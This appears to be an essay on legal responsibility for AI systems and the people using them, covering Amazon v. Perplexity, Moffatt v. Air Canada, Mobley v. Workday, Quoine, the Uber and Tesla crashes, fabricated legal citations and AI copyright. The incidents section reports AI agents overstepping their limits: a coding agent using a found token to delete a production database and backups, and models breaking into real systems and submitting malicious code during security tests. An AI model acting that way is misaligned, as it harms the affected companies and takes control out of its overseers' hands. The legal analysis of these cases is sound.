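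The European and Californian laws place their duties on organisations, so they do not punish a reviewer for missing an error, but they do not protect her either. A radiologist who had the authority to override the software but no time to look properly can still face a negligence claim under ordinary law. The hospital could even cite the override function that Article 14 requires as proof that she was in control. These laws do not give a reviewer an immunity like the UK's when her employer made real review impossible.

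The UK approach would be hard to copy because it needs a clear line between the car driving and the person driving. Under the act, it must be possible to establish which feature, if any, was engaged at a given moment. The man with the robotic arm could perhaps benefit from a similar rule, if a log showed when the software took over the reach and he could not stop it. Radiology has no equivalent moment, because the radiologist reads the scan with the software's label already in front of her.

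### Whether a review duty excuses a poor system

Green argues that review duties can do harm even when everyone complies with them. An agency can adopt an algorithm it doubts by promising that a person will check the results, and can then blame that person when something goes wrong. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the companies that supplied the system more responsible than the detectives who used it.

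The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on the same promise in *State v. Loomis*. It let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, because the judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the trial court would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score if it may only inform sentences that judges would have reached anyway.

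Organisations usually buy software because it outperforms their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Most of the research Green reviews found that people do this badly, often overriding good advice and accepting bad advice.

Some of the evidence Green cites suggests that human review can help. Reviewers can do better if they record a judgement before seeing the software's suggestion, and an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff using a child welfare screening tool overrode many of its errors. Green does not propose abolishing review, which would leave a dismissed worker or a rejected borrower with nobody to appeal to. He wants agencies to publish evidence that the algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and to win public approval before they use the algorithm.

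Green's objection is therefore strongest where human review is the only safeguard. SB 947 comes close to relying on review alone, because an employer may use an inaccurate system as long as a manager corroborates its output. The objection applies less to the EU's AI Act, because providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The UK act is nearest to what Green recommends, because the government must be satisfied that a car is safe without a supervisor before the person in the driving seat may stop supervising it.

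## Court decisions and incidents involving AI agents

The UK's act on self-driving cars specifies when the person in the driving seat stops being responsible for the driving. No legislature has set such rules for shopping software, so the first American appeals court to decide whether an AI agent breaks hacking law had to apply a statute from 1986. The outcome of that case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, depended on who "accesses" a website when a customer sends an AI agent there to shop.

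### How the Comet Assistant works

Perplexity, an AI start-up, makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's own computer. It has an optional AI agent, the Assistant. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes what happens when a user tells the Assistant to find something on Amazon:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
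2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, along with the user's instructions.
3. Perplexity's servers send back directions for the next step on the page.
4. The Assistant carries out that step in the browser.

Amazon's computers exchange data only with the user's browser, but Perplexity provides the instructions on where to click. The user chooses the goal and supplies the account.

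Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI agents into its store. It wanted Comet to use a distinct user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the software making a request, which would also have let Amazon block the Assistant. Perplexity declined. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to Amazon's complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. Amazon sued in November.

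### The March 2026 injunction

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorisation, and obtains information from it. It is a criminal law, but a victim with losses of at least $5,000 can also sue.

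On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can make before trial if the claimant seems likely to win and meets other conditions. She called it a close question. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), her main reason was that Amazon had not authorised the access, and that its customers' permission did not change this.

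That reasoning came from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures ran a service that accessed users' Facebook accounts with their permission. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the court held that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users have shared their passwords with it, and that a company that continues to access the platform after receiving a cease-and-desist letter violates the CFAA. Amazon had sent Perplexity such a letter.

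The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold within days while considering Perplexity's appeal (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

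### Who accessed Amazon

The judges did not find the answer obvious. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, and said that much depended on finding the right analogy. A report carried by Stockopedia quotes Judge John Hinderaker asking, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

On 4 August 2026, the panel ruled for Perplexity and lifted the injunction. In an opinion by Judge Milan Smith, it found that Perplexity's own computers do not communicate with Amazon's. It also rejected the possibility that Perplexity gains access through the Assistant, holding that the user accesses Amazon "with the help of the Assistant".

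The panel also excluded the Assistant itself, because "whoever" in the CFAA means a person and the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the panel's authorities for this reading of "whoever": a dictionary and a definition elsewhere in the federal criminal code that covers companies as well as individuals.

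This part of the reasoning is sound, but it shows only that the software cannot be the one who accessed Amazon. It does not settle whether Perplexity or the user did, because a company is also a "whoever", and people and companies can both act through tools. To choose between them, the panel drew on *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision, for the idea that access means entering a computer system. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not, by themselves, amount to entering Amazon's servers.

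The panel then invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. The rule applied to Amazon's civil claim because the same words define the crime. If Perplexity's access were unlawful, customers who used the Assistant might be criminals for helping it gain access, and the panel thought Congress was unlikely to have wanted that. It also considered Amazon's reading far removed from the statute's purpose of preventing hacking.

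The panel distinguished *Power Ventures*, the obvious precedent against its conclusion, because most of the analysis there concerned authorisation, not access. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) adds that the 2016 court had assumed, without much discussion, that Power Ventures itself had accessed Facebook. The panel also compared *Meta v. BrandTotal*, where a district court found that a browser extension did not access Meta's servers when it passively collected data that Meta had already sent to users. The panel accepted that the Assistant does more than passively collect data, but as in *BrandTotal*, no computer belonging to the developer contacted the website's servers.

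The ruling on Californian law is harder to defend. The state statute covers anyone who causes a computer to be accessed, and its definition of access includes "causing input to" a computer. Perplexity's servers send the Assistant instructions for acting on Amazon's pages, so Perplexity arguably causes the input. The panel recognised that the definition may be broader, but held that the inquiry still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user.

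Amazon's evidence of harm also failed to persuade the panel. Amazon had argued that the Assistant gives customers a worse shopping experience, but the panel thought customers would blame the Assistant for that, since they had chosen to use it (SCC Online, *AI assistant or user?*, 2026). The panel found the evidence on cybersecurity risks limited.

### The limits of the ruling

The panel wrote, "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, and specifically mentioned tort claims. If the Assistant bought the wrong goods or damaged a shop's systems, this ruling would not protect Perplexity from a negligence claim.

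ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the panel also left these CFAA questions open: whether Perplexity lacked authorisation, whether Amazon had lost $5,000, and whether a developer with more control over its AI agent might itself be accessing a website. The appeal concerned a temporary order based on early evidence, so even the finding that the user accessed Amazon is a prediction about how the case will probably end.

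On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing. Amazon argued that the panel had failed to defer to the trial judge's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, according to MLex (2026). The court denied the request on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

The case then went back to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers, and that Amazon is now relying on contract law. The accusation is unproven, but if it concerns contact between the two companies' servers, it disputes the fact on which the Ninth Circuit decided the appeal. The trial court could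 then reach a different result without disagreeing with the Ninth Circuit about the law.

### What users gained, and what they risk

For now, American shoppers in the western states have some freedom to delegate their shopping to an AI agent. Under the Ninth Circuit's reading, a retailer cannot easily use hacking law to stop a company from offering them an agent that works through their own browser. But Amazon can still try to block the agent, and customers have no claim against Amazon if it succeeds.

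The ruling also treats the user as the one who acted on Amazon's site. In a footnote, the panel noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, which bind customers. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* quotes conditions addressed to people who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", and argues that if anyone is breaking them, it is the customers, not Perplexity.

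The legal scholar Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now also bring hacking claims against users. Such claims seem unlikely to succeed, because customers are entitled to enter their own accounts and the panel relied on Congress's presumed wish to spare them from liability. A contract claim is legally more plausible, but Amazon has little to gain from suing its customers and would more likely close their accounts.

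Contract claims can succeed against companies. Ropes & Gray cites *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data did not violate the CFAA. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction. Perplexity could defeat Amazon's hacking claim and still lose on contract if Amazon can show that Perplexity agreed to its terms.

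On 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking another AI agent, Meta's new assistant Muse. Users saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Amazon told reporters that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords and payment details without seeing them.

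Muse may also be easier to challenge under the CFAA than Perplexity's Comet. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent from shopping on users' behalf* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a design in which each user's Muse runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of Meta's infrastructure. If that machine contacts Amazon directly, Meta's computers are accessing Amazon, which Perplexity's did not do. A customer who asked Muse for printer ink would have given the same instruction as one who asked Comet, and would have had the same control over what happened next. Yet a court might find that Meta accessed Amazon in the first case and that the customer did so herself in the second.

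### Critics and defenders

Amazon's main criticism is that the ruling weakens website owners' power to set terms of entry, although they are in the best position to guard against the "rogue actions and unintended consequences" of AI agents. This has some merit, because a shop that cannot tell software from customers will find it harder to limit the damage when the software malfunctions. However, the argument better supports requiring AI agents to identify themselves than letting shops exclude them, and Amazon wanted identification partly so that it could exclude the Assistant.

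Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, suggests that the ruling gives developers a strong incentive to build AI agents that work through users' browsers and devices. The law firm Wilson Sonsini already advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools visit. This design would change who counts as accessing a site without giving users more control over what the software does there.

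*Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, defends the ruling. The institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also backed Perplexity. McCarthy, who had called the trial court's effort "shockingly poor", thinks the Ninth Circuit replaced a bad precedent with a better one.

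The defenders seem right about the hacking statute. People should be able to tell in advance whether they are committing a crime, and it is easier to establish which computer contacted Amazon than how much control each party had. But the test is a poor guide to responsibility in general. The shopper who ends up with forty cartridges did not choose the clicks that ordered them. A court that called the purchase her act merely because her browser sent the order would ignore most of what happened.

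Goldman compares two older cases with different outcomes. In *Cablevision*, a court held that customers of a remote video recording service, rather than the company, made the copies because they pressed the button. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a company supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets and, as Goldman understands the facts, kept helping them use it. Ticketmaster won against the supplier. Goldman concludes that an AI company may become the legally relevant actor if it does enough to help its users, but that nobody yet knows how much help is enough.

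### Chatbots, hiring software and trading programs

Courts have held a different party responsible when the claim was not about hacking. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

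Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed its customer a duty of care and did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and the customer lost money by reasonably relying on it. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages.

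The tribunal in *Moffatt* could easily decide who was responsible, because Air Canada deployed the chatbot and the customer only asked it a question. The tribunal did not have to consider whether the chatbot's developer was also at fault. *Moffatt* would be much less useful in a dispute over a miscommunication between an airline's chatbot and a passenger's AI agent.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns a supplier of recruitment software. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than a hundred jobs with companies that used Workday's software and that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday for discrimination. Workday responded that it was not his prospective employer.

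In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California allowed the main part of Mobley's claim against Workday to continue. Federal discrimination statutes include an employer's agents in their definition of an employer. Mobley had alleged that employers delegated to Workday the job of screening applicants and rejecting some of them, so Workday could be liable as their legal agent. The legal agent here is the company, and Lin did not hold that software can be one. She distinguished Workday's role from that of companies that make programs such as spreadsheets, which take over no part of the hiring decision.

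In May 2025, the judge allowed the age discrimination claims to go forward as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates or whether it rejected anyone without human involvement. At the pleading stage, she had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true.

Workday and Perplexity both supplied software that made choices for a customer, but the courts treated them very differently, partly because the statutes have different purposes. Discrimination law reaches beyond the employer so that a company cannot avoid it by outsourcing a decision, whereas courts read criminal law narrowly. The courts also asked different questions. Lin asked what job the employer had handed over, while the Ninth Circuit asked whose computer had entered Amazon's. A court that asked Lin's question about the Comet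 Assistant would find that the user had delegated the shopping, which would be better evidence of who had control than whose computer made the connection.

### Whose knowledge counts

*Quoine v. B2C2*, a 2020 decision of Singapore's Court of Appeal, is closer to the case of the forty cartridges. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded using a program. In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine disabled part of its system, and the exchange ran short of orders. The exchange's software automatically sold the holdings of some customers who had borrowed to trade. The only offers left came from B2C2's program, at a fallback price that its programmer had set for times when market data was lacking. B2C2 therefore sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine discovered this the next day and cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

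Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. Under Singapore law, they were void only if B2C2 knew of the other side's mistake, or at least suspected it and chose not to check. Because no human at B2C2 was aware of the trades when they happened, the majority considered the programmer's state of mind from the time of writing the program until the trades took place. The programmer had set the fallback price to protect B2C2 and had not foreseen that somebody would trade at it by mistake, so the majority upheld the contracts.

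Jonathan Mance, the one dissenting judge, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He had no doubt that such a trader would have recognised a fundamental mistake. This seems the better approach for software that trades unsupervised. Otherwise, a company benefits from having nobody watching, since a human trader who saw the same prices could not have claimed ignorance.

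The shopper would probably lose under the majority's test, because whoever programmed the shop's website did not expect her AI agent to order ink for the wrong printer. Under Mance's test, she could ask how a shopkeeper who knew her purchase history would have reacted to an order for forty cartridges, but the answer would be much less clear than for a price 250 times too high.

*Quoine* also may not apply to AI agents. The majority stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so it was reasonable to look to the programmer's knowledge. The developer of a large AI model has no comparable knowledge of how the model will handle a particular order.

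| Case | Who answered for the software | Ground | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) | The user, as the person who accessed Amazon | "Access" means entering a computer system; "whoever" means a person | Appeals court, on a temporary order |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) | The airline that deployed the chatbot | Negligent misrepresentation | Small claims tribunal, not binding on courts |
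| *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) | Possibly the supplier, as the employers' legal agent | Employers delegated the screening of applicants | Trial court, on unproven allegations |
| *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020) | The trading company, through its programmer's knowledge | The programmer did not know of the mistake | Singapore's highest court, after a full trial |

None of these courts treated the software as a party, which supports the view that judges will look for a person or company behind it, but four cases on four different legal questions cannot show a broader trend. These disputes were also unusual in reaching court. Amazon can afford a long lawsuit over a principle, and the Air Canada passenger could use a cheap tribunal. A shopper with an unwanted delivery usually has neither the money nor a good reason to sue, and a company that has lost data may prefer a private settlement.

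### Incidents without a judgment

In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, reported that an AI agent had deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running on one of Anthropic's Claude models. According to Crane, it was working on a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. Railway later recovered the data.

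Nobody at PocketOS had asked for a deletion, but several parties had made one possible. PocketOS had left a powerful token where the AI agent could find it. Railway's system accepted the command without requiring confirmation and stored the backups with the original data. Cursor and Anthropic had built an AI agent that guessed when it should have stopped. A court would probably begin with the contracts between these companies, which in this industry usually limit the supplier's liability. In California, AB 316 would prevent Cursor and Anthropic from arguing in their defense that the AI agent had acted autonomously, but they could still argue that PocketOS had left the token accessible.

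When Crane asked for an explanation, the AI agent listed the rules it had broken, which newspapers called a confession. An employee's confession would be good evidence of what the employee had known at the time. The agent's text is much weaker evidence, because a language model can write a plausible account of its reasons without having any reliable record of what led to the earlier action, so the log of commands is more useful to a court.

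More serious incidents happened during security tests, in which researchers have AI models attack computer systems to assess the models' abilities. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

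Judge Hinderaker's question about intent has some practical importance in these cases because the CFAA punishes intentional access. If the software is only a tool, the intent that matters is that of the people running the test, who believed the target was simulated. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the model cannot be the offender either. A real company may therefore suffer a break-in that would be a crime if a person had done it deliberately, yet nobody would be guilty. This is a responsibility gap in criminal law, although the company could still bring a negligence claim against whoever failed to isolate the test.

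Some observers would look for something like intent in the models' behaviour. Anthropic judged that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. In criminal law, recklessness normally means knowingly taking a risk, and the models' behaviour cannot prove that they knew of one. A system can ignore evidence because it registered the evidence but gave it little weight, or because the evidence never affected its output.

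In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. According to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), this did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

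If a human defendant described an act as harmful when asked about it separately, a prosecutor would call that knowledge of wrongdoing. A model's answer shows only that it can classify the act as harmful, not that this classification played any part when it attacked. Civil courts can mostly avoid the problem by asking whether the people who ran the test took reasonable care. After the incidents of 2026, those people would find it hard to argue that such an escape was unforeseeable.

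## Drivers, lawyers, clinicians and authors who relied on AI

Prosecutors can charge the person who was supposed to be supervising a machine, although they cannot charge software that breaks into a company's computers. Arizona prosecutors charged such a supervisor after the first death caused by a fully autonomous test car.

### Two crashes

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with Rafaela Vasquez behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. According to FOX 29's *Driver in deadly Tempe Uber crash pleads guilty to endangerment*, prosecutors said Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the show and was looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone.

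Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison. Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty* reported that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Under the plea agreement, completing probation would reduce the offence to a misdemeanor, according to ABC15. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber.

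The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but does not punish anyone, named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. Newsday reports that the contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate safety procedures, Uber's ineffective oversight of its drivers and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her. Uber had disabled the carmaker's automatic emergency braking while its own software was driving, and the car gave Vasquez no useful warning. Uber had also cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

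In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that outcomes like this follow a pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argued, the nearest human absorbs the blame, even if they had little control, which protects the technology and its makers. Her main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. They make the idea plausible, but two accidents cannot show how common the pattern is.

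The Vasquez case fits the part of the claim about blame, because she was the only person convicted. It fits the part about control less well, because she could have been looking at the road, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least lessen the impact. But Uber controlled how likely it was that one of its drivers would eventually stop looking. It had decided that one person should sit for hours watching a car that usually drove correctly, and people are bad at that kind of watching.

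In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a civil court divided the blame for a fatal crash between Tesla and the driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The claimants argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and exaggerated what it could do. Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator.

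In August 2025, jurors found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Those sums are Tesla's share, about a third of the full compensation.

| Millions of dollars | Benavides's estate | Angulo | Total |
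|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensation | 59.0 | 70.0 | 129.0 |
| McGee's share (67%) | 39.5 | 46.9 | 86.4 |
| Tesla's share (33%) | 19.5 | 23.1 | 42.6 |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | | | 200.0 |
| Tesla's total | | | 242.6 |

Jurors gave Tesla a third of the fault but made it liable for about 74% of the combined $329 million in damages. The difference came from punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct and made Tesla's bill almost six times as large. McGee had settled with the claimants before the trial, so the verdict did not determine what he paid. Florida law generally makes each party pay only its own share of compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive would make the manufacturer of a defective car liable for all of the compensation, but it does not provide for punitive damages.

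Tesla asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business group, told the court that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt non-standard features. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in a separate filing that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible enough to punish, according to WLF's *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026).

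The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The limit would help Tesla only if the court based it on Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages. Punitive damages would then be at most about $128 million, and the total would fall to about $170 million. A limit based on the full $129 million would be higher than the jury's award and would change nothing.

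So far, *Benavides* counts against the moral crumple zone as a general rule. McGee received most of the fault, but he had a good deal of control, and the jury still held the manufacturer partly responsible. The procedure may explain much of the contrast with Vasquez. A civil jury can divide fault into percentages, whereas a criminal court convicts a particular defendant or does not, and a prosecutor may find a distracted driver easier to convict than a company with bad procedures. (The UK's immunity for users of self-driving cars would have helped neither driver, because both systems needed constant supervision.)

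Both cases are famous partly because they were firsts or exceptions. Tesla had won two California jury trials over Autopilot crashes in 2023, and many similar claims settle. Anyone who knows only the $243 million verdict would overestimate how often manufacturers lose.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers have left a much longer public record. Language models sometimes produce citations to nonexistent cases, and some lawyers have copied them into court filings. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of decisions that deal with such material. It had 2,334 entries when Robert interviewed him in November for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Eleven months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) had put the figure at 712.

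The problem may have peaked. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a decline he attributes largely to better AI models and tools. He had logged 117 for the fourth quarter when it was little more than half over. The later figures may rise because courts take time to rule.

Most American entries concern people without a lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October and found 885 entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The database marked 116 of the 587 as leading to a professional sanction. An overlapping group of 158 had a dollar figure attached, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These figures include orders to pay the other side's legal fees, so the typical fine is probably smaller.

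Many lawyers receive only a warning or an order to explain themselves, but some face harsher consequences. A federal court in Alabama disqualified a lawyer for six months over four false quotations, according to Charlotin's database. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that a Canadian tribunal ordered a lawyer to pay the Law Society of Ontario that amount, which an expert called the highest in the country.

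A lawyer's reliance on AI can also harm clients. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer whose false citations led the judge to impose case-terminating sanctions, which end a lawsuit without an ordinary decision on its merits. The client then loses the case over citations they may never have seen.

American federal courts rely mainly on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the filing's legal claims. The rule does not mention AI, but it makes the signer responsible whether the error came from software, a junior colleague or a textbook. Florida has been more explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that filers there must now verify that the authorities they cite "exist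 and are accurately cited".

Using a specialist product is no defence. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found errors in 17% to 33% of answers from an earlier generation of legal research tools. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a product from the legal publisher that owns Westlaw. The Sixth Circuit said the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers.

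Judges have punished dishonesty more readily than reliance on AI. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made false AI citations a well-known problem, the judge fined the lawyers $5,000 after finding that they had consciously avoided the truth and misled the court. A Colorado lawyer who noticed his false citations before a hearing, said nothing and then blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day, with most of the suspension stayed. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

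These lawyers do not fit the moral crumple zone, because looking up a case takes a few minutes and usually shows clearly whether it exists. The radiologist with a mislabelled scan has no equivalent check, because she must answer the same difficult question the software got wrong. Rules that work for citations are therefore a poor model for supervising judgements.

The database counts court decisions rather than errors, so it omits false citations that nobody noticed. It also cannot show an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings were written with AI's help. Lawyers are probably overrepresented among professionals caught relying on AI, because their opponents have good reason to check their work and judges publish the results, while a doctor's mistake may never be known outside a patient's file.

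### Doctors who follow or ignore AI advice

Medical boards in the United States have taken much the same position as the courts did with lawyers. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline doctors, issued guidance in 2024 that holds the doctor ultimately responsible for using AI. A doctor who follows an AI's recommendation should be able to give a reason, and one who departs from it should record why and be ready to defend the decision if the patient does badly. The guidance does not bind the state boards, but it suggests how they might judge a complaint.

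The radiologist would therefore have to explain her decision whether or not she agrees with the label. If she agrees, the label alone is not an adequate reason. If she disagrees and is wrong, the label is evidence against her. Writing down her reasons takes time, but it may encourage her to think.

Courts have said less. When Mello and Guha reviewed American litigation for the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, they found few decisions about AI and had to reason largely from cases about other medical software. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what the ordinary standard of care means for a doctor who receives AI advice. Suppose a program recommends an unusually high dose of a cancer drug:

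- If the doctor gives the usual dose and the patient would have done better on the higher one, the doctor is probably not liable, because the usual dose was standard care.
- If the doctor gives the higher dose and it harms the patient, the doctor probably is liable, because the treatment departed from standard care.

The safest course for the doctor is to use AI to confirm what colleagues would do anyway. That protects patients from strange recommendations, but it also wastes the software's most valuable advice, which is the advice that differs from normal practice. The incentive could reverse if consulting such programs becomes standard care, since a doctor who ignored a good one would then be departing from that standard.

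### Copyright and patents in joint work

Lawyers and doctors answer for everything they sign. People who make pictures with AI have found it much harder to own everything they make.

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court held in March 2025 that US copyright requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had applied to register an image and named his "Creativity Machine" as its only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. *Copyrighting AI and Art* (IP & Media Law Updates, 2026) points out that the appeals court did not decide how much human contribution is enough for copyright, because Thaler had claimed none.

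The best available guidance on authors' use of AI is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). The Office concludes that using AI as an assisting tool does not remove copyright protection, but that purely AI-generated material gets none. Prompts alone are not enough for protection, because they "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectable ideas" and the user cannot closely predict or control the result. People can still own the copyright in what they visibly added, such as an arrangement of several images or later changes.

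Jason Allen is challenging that position in a federal court in Colorado. His picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won first place in the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. He made it with the image generator Midjourney, entering at least 624 prompts according to Reed Smith, and then refined it in Photoshop. The Copyright Office was willing to register his Photoshop edits if he disclaimed the parts Midjourney generated, but he refused. The case was still undecided in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

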